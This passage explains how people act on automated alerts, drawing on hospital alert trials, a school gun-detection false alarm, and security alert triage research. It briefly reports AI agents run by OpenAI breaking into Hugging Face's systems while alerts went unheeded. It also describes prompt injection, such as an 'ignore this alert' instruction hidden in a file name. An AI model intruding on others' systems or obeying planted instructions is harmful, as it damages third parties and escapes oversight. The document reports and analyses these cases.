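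Still, an explanation of an unfamiliar command is a good example of information that makes checking easier. An analyst who learns that a command downloads and runs a file can look for the file. The search may reveal a wrong explanation, though a hurried analyst could accept a fluent answer without searching. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern among the 25 security practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), though their concern does not show how often it happens.

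### Why awareness is not enough

The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning knew that they should check other indicators, but they did not apply that knowledge when the alert came. Awareness can fail in this way because following a wrong alert doesn't feel like bias. The pilot sees a fire warning, and nothing in the cockpit shows that this is one to doubt. Someone who tried to doubt the machine every time would have to repeat all of its work, which is hard to keep up when the machine is usually right.

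Mitchell and colleagues complain that guidelines and on-screen messages for AI products urge people to review the output and check for mistakes, while the tools needed to do this effectively are "virtually absent". Such messages may shift responsibility to users without improving their decisions.

Information is most likely to improve a decision when it concerns the specific case and is quick to verify. An alert that identifies the source of a scan as the organisation's own scanner, and links to its entry in the device database, would probably help analysts more than a course on automation bias. Adding such details to alerts would not help with attacks that the detector misses, because those attacks produce no alert.

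## What happens after a person has been told?

A reviewer can receive a correct alert, believe it and still make no difference to the outcome. Most of the experiments described so far ended when someone reached a verdict. To learn whether an alert helps, researchers have to follow the people it was meant to protect and compare them with similar people whose alerts nobody saw. Hospitals provide some of the best evidence of this kind because they can show alerts for some patients, hide them for others and compare death rates.

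### Kidney alerts that were almost always right

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. It affects roughly 15% of hospital patients and causes no symptoms, so staff often miss it. A blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, can detect it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin et al., 2021) tested whether an alert would improve patients' outcomes at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island.

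The trial covered 6,030 adults. Whenever someone opened a patient's chart, software checked whether creatinine had risen enough to meet the standard definition of acute kidney injury. If it had, the software randomly assigned the patient to the alert group or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared each time a clinician who could order treatment opened the chart. It had a button to add the injury to the patient's problem list and a link to a set of low-risk tests. Once a clinician had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the pop-up stopped appearing for that clinician for 48 hours. For patients in usual care, the software logged the same alerts without showing them.

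Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the injury; laboratory errors had triggered their alerts. Precision was therefore about 99.8%, which was possible because the alert applied a definition to a test result instead of predicting an illness. A typical patient's alert reached seven clinicians.

| Within the trial | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Injury added to the patient's list of problems | 70.0% | 63.0% |
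| Intravenous drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Injury worsened, or patient needed dialysis or died, within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Died within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Clinicians evidently noticed the alert, since they recorded the injury more often and ordered slightly more fluids and tests, but their patients did no better. The result is compatible with anything from a 7% reduction in the risk of a bad outcome to a 13% increase. Before the trial, the researchers had decided that a 20% reduction would justify interrupting clinicians, and the results make a benefit that large very unlikely.

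The same clinicians treated both groups, so they might have learned from the alerts to look for kidney injury in everyone. That would have hidden some of the benefit, but the researchers found no sign that the difference between the groups changed as the trial went on.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% in usual care. The death rate for such patients at these hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so it is unlikely that the usual-care group had a low death rate by chance. At the four teaching hospitals, the alert group had slightly fewer deaths, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

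Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The two non-teaching hospitals contributed 765 patients and 92 deaths, and may differ from the others in ways unrelated to teaching. The finding therefore justifies further study but does not prove that the alert caused any deaths.

The researchers could not explain the deaths by extra fluids, changes in medication, consultations with specialists, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. The alert may have distracted staff from more important care, or made them feel that they had to do something. Larger hospitals may also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch the resulting mistakes. Ethics boards had let the hospitals enrol patients without consent because the alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.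 Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption was wrong.

### Sepsis alerts that required an answer

A larger trial in Saudi Arabia, called SCREEN, appeared to show that alerts can save lives. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial's plan. Software scanned patients' records for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness, and raised a "possible sepsis" alert if two of these signs appeared within 12 hours.

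After an alert, a pop-up prompted the patient's nurse to notify the medical team and record that a doctor had received the message. When a doctor opened the patient's file, another pop-up prompted them to assess the patient and record whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. A doctor who chose "remind me later" saw the pop-up again the next time they opened the file. The nurse in charge of the ward received a notification on a mobile device. Managers could see on a dashboard how many alerts each ward had answered and how quickly, and they received reports every two weeks.

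The trial used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every ward eventually gets the alert, in random order. At the start, the software ran silently on all 45 wards. The researchers then switched on the alerts for five wards at a time. The design suits a hospital that intends to adopt a system anyway. But the data with alerts comes mostly from later months than the data without them, so anything else that changes over time can distort the comparison. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the COVID-19 pandemic began during the trial.

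Critical Care Reviews, which summarises intensive-care trials, gives results for 60,055 admissions. Among patients who triggered an alert, staff who could see it responded more often:

| Patients who triggered an alert | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor acknowledged the alert | 72.3% | 12.7% |
| Lactate test (a blood test used in sepsis) within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
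| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

Some doctors acknowledged "hidden" alerts, probably because patients moved to wards where the alerts were already active.

In the screening group, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% in the group without screening. After statistical adjustment for the period and the ward, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with screening. Some adjustment was necessary because more of the screened patients had weakened immune systems, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. If the screened patients were sicker, similar death rates could hide a real benefit.

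The benefit appears only in the adjusted figures, though, so it depends on whether the model correctly accounted for the pandemic's effect on these wards. A physician argues in Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* that the trial should not change how hospitals work. He also objects that it counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who died at home after discharge counted as a survivor.

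Another reason for caution is that the estimated benefit is large for so small a change in care. Critical Care Reviews reports one death prevented for every 206 patients screened. About 15% of the screened patients triggered an alert, so if the alerts caused the whole benefit, they prevented roughly one death for every 30 patients who triggered one. Among 30 such patients, the alerts led only two or three more to receive early fluids and two or three more to receive new antibiotics. A large share of those extra treatments would have had to be lifesaving, although the alerts may also have brought forward treatment that patients would have received anyway, which these counts do not include.

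There were signs of harm too. Emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped rose from 0.6% to 1.0% of admissions, and new treatment to replace kidney function rose from 3.6% to 4.5%. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics, became slightly more common. But after adjustment, screened patients were less likely to need drugs to support their blood pressure or to acquire bacteria resistant to several antibiotics.

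Despite these doubts, SCREEN is better evidence than most earlier studies of sepsis alerts, which compared death rates before and after a hospital introduced them. Arabi and colleagues explain why such studies can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 sepsis patients a year and 20 die. It then introduces an alert that finds 50 more patients with milder sepsis, all of whom would have recovered anyway. The death rate falls from 20% to 13%, although 20 people still die. SCREEN avoided this error by counting deaths among all admitted patients instead of only those diagnosed with sepsis.

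### Did the required response make the difference?

The most obvious difference between the two alerts is what staff had to do on receiving them.

| | Kidney trial | SCREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the alert | Clinicians who could order treatment, but not ward nurses or pharmacists | The patient's nurse, the doctor and the nurse in charge |
| Required response | None beyond dealing with the pop-up | Nurse contacts doctor, doctor assesses patient, both record it |
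| Staff training | What the injury is and how the alert works | How the alert works and why early treatment matters |
| Follow-up by managers | None described | Ward dashboards and reports every two weeks |
| Effect on deaths | None overall, more at two hospitals | Lower after adjustment, unchanged before it |

Wilson and colleagues describe their alert as "largely informational". It notified clinicians that a patient had a kidney injury but not, for instance, that the patient was taking a drug that could worsen the injury. Staff training before the trial did not recommend any particular care.

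Adding a defined response to an alert may not be enough to improve patients' outcomes. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined an alert for kidney injury with a *care bundle*, a fixed set of recommended steps, in a trial of 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed the injury more often and intervened more, but patients' kidneys recovered no better in the short term.

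How well the available response works probably matters as much as whether one exists. Early antibiotics can cure the infection behind sepsis, but kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a doctor who learns of it promptly may have no useful way to respond.

A later trial by Wilson's team fits this explanation. The new alert appeared only for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that might worsen it, which gave clinicians a specific decision to make. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that clinicians stopped the drugs significantly more often, and that one subgroup of the more than 5,000 patients did better. The subgroup result is weak evidence, since a trial that examines several subgroups can find a benefit in one by chance. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and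 colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that alerts were linked to less worsening of the injury but not to fewer deaths.

SCREEN's procedure also left doctors free to choose the treatment, requiring them only to assess the patient and record an answer. The hospitals adopted international sepsis guidelines but did not monitor whether staff followed them. Doctors acknowledged 72% of the alerts but ordered a lactate test within 12 hours for only 14% of the patients. Many alerts were false, so some of the other patients will not have needed the test. Even so, the acknowledgement rate was a poor measure of how much care had changed.

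Neither trial can isolate the effect of requiring a response, because everyone who saw the alert in a given trial was given the same procedure. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give all wards the same sepsis alert and require a response in only half of them, chosen at random.

### A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

Outside hospitals, much of what is known about the steps after an alert comes from investigations of individual failures. One of the best documented failures began with an alert that people judged correctly.

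Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland uses Omnilert, software that searches images from thousands of school cameras for guns. Omnilert's staff look at a suspicious image before forwarding it to the school system. According to the school system's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the central safety department then validate or cancel the alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and some other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

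On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The school system gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it |
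| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at the students, detained all four and found no weapon.

The reviewers had reached the right answer within about two minutes. But the cancellation was only another message, and someone who missed it could still pick up the phone. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to a video and paused it to enlarge the image, The Baltimore Banner reported. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed it only after trying to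 contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Sending an alert to many people reduces the risk that nobody sees it, but it also means more people might act on it after it has been cancelled. If each of the 15 recipients independently had a hypothetical 1% chance of missing the cancellation and calling for help, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%.

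The alert also lost its uncertainty as it was passed on. Omnilert had sent trained staff an image of something that might be a gun for them to check, but by the time officers arrived, they were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control over the alert notifications once the police are involved.

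At first, it was unclear whether the principal had broken a rule. According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, the school system's spokesperson initially said that she had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but later clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central safety staff. Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but they could not verify this because nobody produced attendance records.

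The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. An app that looks the same to everyone could show the cancellation beside the image, which is probably more reliable than training people to look for a second text. The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias in the software. The student's grandfather disputes that finding and questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

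On 17 November 2026, the four students sued the school system, the county police and Omnilert, among others. Their allegations have not been tested in court. According to WMAR-2 News, they claim the principal overrode the cancellation, which implies she knew of it. The inspector general reported that she had not noticed it. The students also claim the officers had the picture of the student with the crisps but did not review it before drawing their guns. The school system and the police declined to comment. Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

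Press accounts of the lawsuit differ on when the alert was cancelled. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that it was cancelled after the police had confirmed there was no weapon, which contradicts the school system's timeline. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, which describes the complaint in more detail, matches the school system's timeline, in which officials cancelled the alert within two minutes.

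IBTimes UK also reports an allegation that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. Fewer than 1% of Omnilert's thousands of alerts in the county have required staff to involve the police. If 90% is a typical rating, it cannot be the probability that police are needed, and a principal who read it that way would have greatly overestimated the danger.

Omnilert's rule that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled would have prevented this incident, but it is too strict if taken literally. Safety staff working from a still image and a short clip could wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who can see the gun must be free to call the police. The principal at Kenwood would have been a useful second reviewer if she had known what the first reviewers had decided and why.

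### Two sets of warnings at OpenAI

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems for monitoring ChatGPT, its AI chatbot, flagged the account of a user in Canada. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which at the time was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company therefore applied two thresholds to the same evidence, a lower one for banning a user and a higher one for informing the authorities. A ban stops someone from using that account, but it does not reduce the danger they pose to others, and it may make the company less likely to notice if that danger grows.

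Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted to tell the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI has denied its critics' account of how the decision was made. The remedy depends on who decided. If the reviewers thought the case fell below the threshold, the threshold or their training needs to change. If they recommended a referral and someone overruled them, a lower threshold might have made no difference, and the company would need to settle whose judgement prevails.

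OpenAI later stopped requiring that a user discuss a target, a method and a time before it would consider a referral. These details are good evidence that an attack is imminent, but someone planning an attack has no reason to share all of them with a chatbot.

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had received internal alerts before the breach, but the work continued. OpenAI controlled the agents and could have halted them itself, whereas the question in the Tumbler Ridge case was whether to inform an outside body.

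Halting work in response to an alert causes immediate and visible disruption, while the harm is still uncertain and the alert may be false. Unless someone has clear authority to stop the work, and a rule for when to use it, everyone who sees the alert will find it easier to carry on. Target's security team faced a similar choice in 2013, when its new tool detected the attackers' malware and nobody in Minneapolis acted.

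### Where each chain broke

In all three cases the detector raised an alert before the harm occurred, and the alert reached people. Something different went wrong afterwards in each case.

| Case | What people did with the alert | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kenwood High School | Reviewers cancelled it, then the principal reported it through another channel | *Routing*: the cancellation did not reach everyone who could act on the alert |
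| Tumbler Ridge | Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it | *Threshold*: the case did not meet the company's standard for telling the police |
| Hugging Face | Work continued after internal alerts | *Stopping*: the alerts did not lead anyone to halt the work |

The labels are simplifications. Authority was also part of the problem at Kenwood, because staff were unsure whether a principal could go to the resource officer directly. It also mattered in the Canadian case if OpenAI's leaders did overrule the reviewers.

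Fixing one of these failures can make another more likely. Sending alerts to more people might help when the only recipient lacks the power to act, but at Kenwood the number of recipients was part of the problem. An automatic response could have stopped the agents, but one at Kenwood would have sent armed police at 7:04, before the school system's safety staff had looked at the picture and cancelled the alert. Deadlines and default actions have to take into account the harm a mistaken response would do.

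The conflict is sharpest over when to call the police. Lowering the threshold for referring chat accounts would make the police more likely to hear of the next attacker in time. Officers would also visit the homes of more people who were venting, joking or writing fiction, and the Kenwood students' experience shows how badly such a visit can go. A company will set the threshold badly if it considers only the attack it missed or only the complaints from innocent users.

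The police can reduce this conflict by responding in proportion to the evidence. An officer who telephones someone, or checks for earlier reports about them, does much less harm if the flag is wrong than one who arrives with a gun drawn. A company could then reasonably refer weaker cases, provided it passed on its doubts with the flag. At Kenwood, those doubts had not reached the officers by the time they arrived.

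### Judging a missed warning afterwards

The people who review a flag see it among other flags and do not know which, if any, will be followed by an attack. After an attack, the flag that preceded it looks like an obvious warning. The public hears in the news about the account whose owner later attacked a school, but rarely about similar accounts whose owners did nothing.

Suppose a company bans 1,000 users in a year for messages of similar seriousness, and one of them goes on to kill people. An investigator who starts from the killing will find a flag, a review and a decision not to call the police, and may conclude that the reviewer was careless. But a reviewer who applied the same standard to all 1,000 cases would have been right 999 times. Whether the company should have referred all 1,000 depends on the downsides of a referral and how often one prevents an attack, neither of which can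 be estimated from a single case.

Kenwood is unusual because the investigators published a figure covering the other alerts. Fewer than 1% of the alerts required staff to involve the police, so someone who knew nothing else about an alert should have expected it to be harmless. An alert can be correct and still not require a call to the police, for example if the camera has picked up the gun of an officer on duty, so this figure doesn't show how many alerts were false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit nevertheless describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives.

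Hindsight can distort the judgement of false alarms as well as misses. If the object outside Kenwood High School had been a gun, many people would have praised the principal for persisting after the safety staff had wrongly dismissed it, even though she would have made the same decision from the same picture. Omnilert's spokesperson and the student both already knew what the object was when they described the image. The spokesperson maintains that it still looks like a gun to most people, while the student, who saw the image when the police showed it to him, said that it looked like a bag of chips.

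These decisions can still be criticized on grounds that don't depend on whether harm followed. An investigator can ask whether the alert reached someone with the power to act, whether that person knew what the earlier reviewers had decided, and whether a written rule covered the case. At Kenwood, the cancellation was already on the principal's phone when she reported the alert, so the way it was displayed would have been a fault even if nobody had called the police.

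The hospital trials also suggest a way to track flags that are not followed by harm. For patients in usual care, the software recorded alerts without showing them to anyone, and Wilson and colleagues found that about 79% of those patients did not get worse, need dialysis or die within two weeks. A company that monitors chat accounts could keep similar records of the cases its staff decided not to refer to the police, and have other reviewers reassess a random sample without knowing how the cases turned out. It could not ethically hide a credible threat from the police as part of an experiment, and it will rarely learn what a banned user did next. But the sample would show whether its reviewers treat similar cases alike, and how many more people could get a police visit if the company lowered its threshold for referral.

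## Can the queue be shortened without hiding real cases?

Rechecking old decisions takes time, and the eight analysts on the example network can already open only 288 of their 1,018 daily alerts. Raising the detector's threshold would shorten the queue but lose attacks. A team can instead use information the detector lacks, such as analysts' earlier verdicts, to rank harmless alerts lower, merge them or remove them before anyone sees them. All three methods sometimes hide a real attack, and the team may never find out because nobody looks at the hidden alerts.

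### How a detector learns from its reviewers

Many cases that a detector ranks highly, such as scans by an organisation's own vulnerability scanner, don't interest the analyst. *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that adjusts the detector after each verdict from the analyst so that such cases rank lower.

They start from a detector called Loda, which combines the features of each case in many random ways and draws a histogram for each combination. A case that falls in a sparse part of a histogram is surprising on that histogram. The overall score is a weighted sum:

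score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Here m is the number of histograms, z₁ measures how surprising the case is on the first one (the negative logarithm of the density at that point), and w₁ is that histogram's weight. Loda weights all the histograms equally, although some are better than others at picking out the cases that analysts want. Active Anomaly Discovery changes the weights by repeating four steps:

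1. Score every case and show the analyst the highest-ranked one that has no verdict yet.
2. Ask the analyst whether it is a true anomaly or harmless.
3. Adjust the weights so that known anomalies score above a cutoff, by default the top 3% of cases, and known harmless cases score below it.
4. Rank all the cases again with the new weights.

The loop ends when the analyst has reviewed a fixed number of items, which Das and colleagues expected to be under 100 in most uses.

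In the third step, the method penalises each reviewed case on the wrong side of the cutoff, in proportion to how far it is from the cutoff. It also penalises weights that are far from equal, so that a few verdicts can't ruin a detector that worked reasonably well. If every verdict so far is "harmless", the case at the cutoff stands in for a true anomaly. The first few verdicts are therefore useful even in a low-precision queue, where nearly all of them will be "harmless".

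An invented example with three simple measures shows the effect:

| Case | Odd hour | Data sent | Machines contacted | Score with equal weights | Score after one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own scanner | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Malware spreading between machines | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Login with a stolen password | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Each measure starts with a weight of one third. The analyst opens the scanner alert and marks it harmless, so the weight on machines contacted falls to 0.2 and the other two weights rise to 0.4 each. The stolen password moves from third place to first, as the analyst would want. But the malware drops from second place to last, because it also stood out for the machines it contacted.

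Das and colleagues tested the method on public datasets covering subjects such as shellfish, mammograms and network attacks. Within 60 or 100 reviews, it always did better than Loda without feedback. However, the simulated reviewer was never wrong, and anomalies made up between 0.9% and 7% of the cases, far more than the 0.002% of events that are attacks on the example network.

### Results on security data

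*AI2*, also published in 2016, by Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, described a system that combined several outlier detectors with a second model trained on analysts' verdicts. They tested it on 3.6 billion lines of real logs. After 12 weeks, with analysts reviewing 200 events a day, the system detected 86.8% of attacks, compared with 7.9% for the outlier detectors alone. The average improvement was smaller, at 3.4 times.

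The system's false positive rate was 4.4%. If 200 reviews a day correspond to that rate, the system scored only about 4,500 cases a day, presumably after combining many log lines into each case. On a network with a million separate events a day, the same rate would produce about 44,000 false alerts.

Researchers later adapted Active Anomaly Discovery to other detectors and fields. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) applies it to Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and treats a case as unusual if few splits are needed to separate it from the rest. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) extends it to data that arrives continuously and adds a test for changes in what normal data looks like. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) describes a version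 for astronomy that adjusts the weights only when the expert rejects a candidate.

*Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) tried a simpler form of feedback on computers that a "red team" had attacked as an exercise. The detector ranked programs, files and network connections, very few of which were part of the attack.

| Computer | Malicious items | Reviews before the first find, no feedback | Reviews before the first find, with feedback |
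|---|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | 42 of 137,000 | 42.7 | 2.7 |
| Host 2 | 51 of 372,000 | 61.8 | 8.1 |
| Host 3 | 51 of 78,000 | 41.4 | 21.0 |

The reviewer marked every item before the first malicious one as harmless, so the whole gain came from moving similar harmless items down the list. The reviewer was again simulated and always correct. Even after 500 reviews, many malicious items had not been found because they behaved normally. Siddiqui and colleagues present the method as a way to find a starting point from which analysts would trace the rest of the attack themselves.

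The best recent evidence from a working network comes from Google. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for several kinds of attack, including *reverse shells*, in which a compromised computer connects to the attacker's machine and gives the attacker control. A deliberately loose rule first cuts about 250 billion log events a day to 70,000. A small model then scores those and passes on about five. After duplicates are merged, analysts receive roughly one reverse-shell ticket every two days.

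Momeni and colleagues compared a model trained once with one that they retrained every day on analysts' verdicts. Both classified the distinct commands from a year of Google's logs:

| | Trained once | Retrained daily |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks found | 43 | 53 |
| False positives | 107 | 30 |
| Precision | 29% | 64% |

The retrained model also found all 43 attacks that the other one did. It therefore improved on both counts, which changing the threshold could not have done. But the comparison doesn't measure how many attacks both models missed.

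Precision generally rose across four types of detection in daily use between September 2023 and May 2025. Momeni and colleagues calculated it over the latest 100 tickets. The reverse-shell detector produced one ticket every two days, so 100 tickets cover about seven months, and a sudden drop in its precision could take a long time to show.

### Verdicts that are missing or wrong

In all these systems, analysts give verdicts mainly on cases that the detector ranks highly. On the example network, two attacks a day score below the threshold and never get a verdict, so retraining on verdicts won't make the detector flag them. If the detector also updates its model of normal behaviour from recent logs, it may start to classify these attacks as normal.

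A detector's precision can rise even while it misses a whole class of real cases. Suppose a detector gets better at spotting stolen passwords but never flags employees who copy files slowly. A growing share of its alerts will be true cases, all of them stolen passwords, and nothing in the record will show that it misses the slow copying.

Asking analysts to label random unflagged events would hardly help, because a sample of 300 from the million daily events would have about a 0.06% chance of including one of the two missed attacks. Momeni and colleagues argue that analysts should label only the highest-scoring events, because attacks are so rare that each one found still improves the model. This is a sensible use of analysts' time, and the ten extra attacks support it. But feedback helps mostly with cases that resemble earlier ones, and analysts who label only the highest-scoring events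 will never label an example of a technique that never scores highly.

Invented examples can fill part of this gap. Google's team had a language model write 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless commands for each type of attack, which took about 20 minutes. For reverse shells, a detector trained on these examples had an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for one trained on a set that an expert had spent several days assembling. The invented examples can include attacks that no analyst has seen in the queue, but only ones that the model can produce or the person instructing it can think of.

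Even existing verdicts may be wrong. Momeni and colleagues note that an analyst may escalate a ticket for reasons unrelated to the command that triggered it, or close it because of some other issue. Tiredness also leads analysts to wrongly close alerts rather than wrongly escalate them, because closing an alert is the easiest response.

The eight analysts open about five real attacks a day. If they missed 30% of them, as Wolfe's participants did with rare targets, they would label about 46 real attacks a month as harmless. A model trained on those verdicts would rank similar attacks lower, so analysts would see fewer of them and have fewer chances to correct the mistake.

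Drug-allergy alerts would be an even worse source of training data. A model that suppressed every one of them would match the Birmingham prescribers' decisions 98.9% of the time, but it would also hide the warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions.

Google's system steadily reduces each verdict's influence to zero over 180 days. This limits the damage from an isolated mistake and helps the model keep up with changes in the network. It doesn't help if analysts keep making the same mistake, since new wrong verdicts replace the expired ones.

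### Suppression rules and grouping

A team can shorten a queue without machine learning by using a *suppression rule*, which discards alerts that match a fixed description, such as scans from the address of the organisation's own scanner. The rule works well as long as the harmless cause stays the same and nobody else can imitate it. But an attacker who took control of the scanner could search the whole network without raising an alert.

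Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways overloaded analysts cope, and warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. Narrowing a detection rule carries a similar risk. In an example from Google's team, a loose rule for reverse shells also catches a harmless command that checks whether a connection is open. An engineer removes the false alarm by requiring a pair of characters that appears in the attack but not in the harmless command. The rule then misses another way of writing the same attack.

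Grouping related alerts shortens the queue without necessarily discarding anything. In the European security operations centre that Moosmann and colleagues studied, one scanner caused 15 alerts, which an analyst could have handled as a single case. Grouping can also reveal an attack. A suspicious email, an unusual login and a large file transfer might each look unimportant, but together they suggest that someone has stolen a password and is using it. Risk-based alerting, a related method, adds up points for each user or machine and alerts an analyst only when the total crosses a threshold. According to Ndichu and colleagues, suppliers report large reductions in alert volume, but there is little peer-reviewed evidence.

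DeepCASE, a system from 2022, groups alerts by the events that preceded them. A neural network summarises those events and estimates which of them mattered to each alert. The system then clusters alerts with similar histories, and the analyst gives one verdict for each cluster. In its developers' evaluation, DeepCASE cut analysts' work by about 90% and underestimated the risk of fewer than 0.001% of cases.

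Analysts can save time by giving one verdict to a whole cluster of alerts, but if they misjudge a cluster of 50, all 50 alerts get the wrong label. Ndichu and colleagues add that an attacker might be able to insert extra events that make an attack's history look harmless.

### Language models and learning to defer

A language model can do much of the triage itself. It can look up the user and the device, search for related events, and write a summary with a proposed verdict. Ndichu and colleagues describe systems in which several models split the investigation.

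The main dangers are invented facts and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. An alert often includes text the attacker wrote, such as a file name or the subject line of an email. A model might follow an instruction like "ignore this alert" in a file name, whereas a human analyst would become more suspicious on seeing it.

In a 2023 trial by Microsoft, novice analysts with the company's Security Copilot worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, the 149 participants knew whether they had it, and the product ran on GPT-4, which far stronger models have since replaced. Ndichu and colleagues found that none of the standard benchmarks for language models in security directly measures triage accuracy on real alerts. A team therefore has little published evidence on how many real attacks a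 current model would wrongly dismiss.

Cost also limits where a team can use these models. Google's team judged large language models impractical for scoring its full stream of logs. A language model has far less to process if it reads only the alerts that remain after cheaper filters have removed most events.

Any screening method needs a rule for which cases still go to a person. The usual rule is to send the cases the model is least certain about. *Learning to defer* trains a model to take the person's accuracy into account as well. Suppose the model correctly judges 90% of a certain type of alert. Those alerts should go to analysts if analysts get 97% of them right, but the model should decide if analysts get only 80% right.

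To make this comparison, the system needs the person's verdicts on all types of case, including those the model normally handles, so the problem of missing verdicts returns. L2DHF, a system for security alerts, reportedly sent analysts 37% fewer alerts and classified critical alerts more accurately. But its developers used simulated feedback on public datasets, and Ndichu and colleagues criticise its unusual measure of accuracy and undisclosed baselines.

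Conklin and colleagues propose that the division of work between person and system should also depend on how busy the person is. Their design estimates a submarine operator's workload from data such as the vessel's depth and the number of ships nearby. When the workload rises, the system handles more low-value alerts itself. It separately estimates how exposed the network is to attack, and refers more alerts to people when the exposure is greater. They acknowledge that an operator who sees the machine handle more cases may start to approve its decisions without checking.

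### Which results come from live operations

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 records and graded the 87 they treat as core studies by the quality of their evidence. Only a small subset reached the top grade, which is for work in production or in the field. Most research on grouping alerts into attacks uses public benchmarks, and 9 of the 11 studies that the survey presents as representative relied on data from one US defence research programme.

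| Method | Reported result | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on verdicts (Momeni and colleagues) | 77 fewer false positives and 10 more attacks found in a year of logs | Google's own logs; precision also measured in daily use |
| Filtering alerts (Ban and colleagues) | 53% fewer false positives | A company's logs, with no long-term follow-up |
| Grouping by history (DeepCASE) | About 90% less work | A company's data, plus synthetic data |
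| Language-model assistant (Microsoft) | 26% faster work | A trial with novices, run by the supplier |
| Learning to defer (L2DHF) | 37% fewer alerts sent to analysts | Simulated feedback on public datasets |

Ban co-wrote the survey, though colleagues without a conflict of interest graded the survey team's own studies. Results from a company's stored data are also weaker evidence than results from daily use, because analysts may behave differently once a filter changes what they see.

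### Adding a screen to the example network

Suppose that the eight analysts install a second model to screen their 1,018 alerts. It keeps 95% of the true ones and removes 80% of the false ones:

| | Before the screen | Passed to analysts | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 18 | 17.1 | 0.9 |
| False alerts | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Total | 1,018 | 217.1 | 800.9 |

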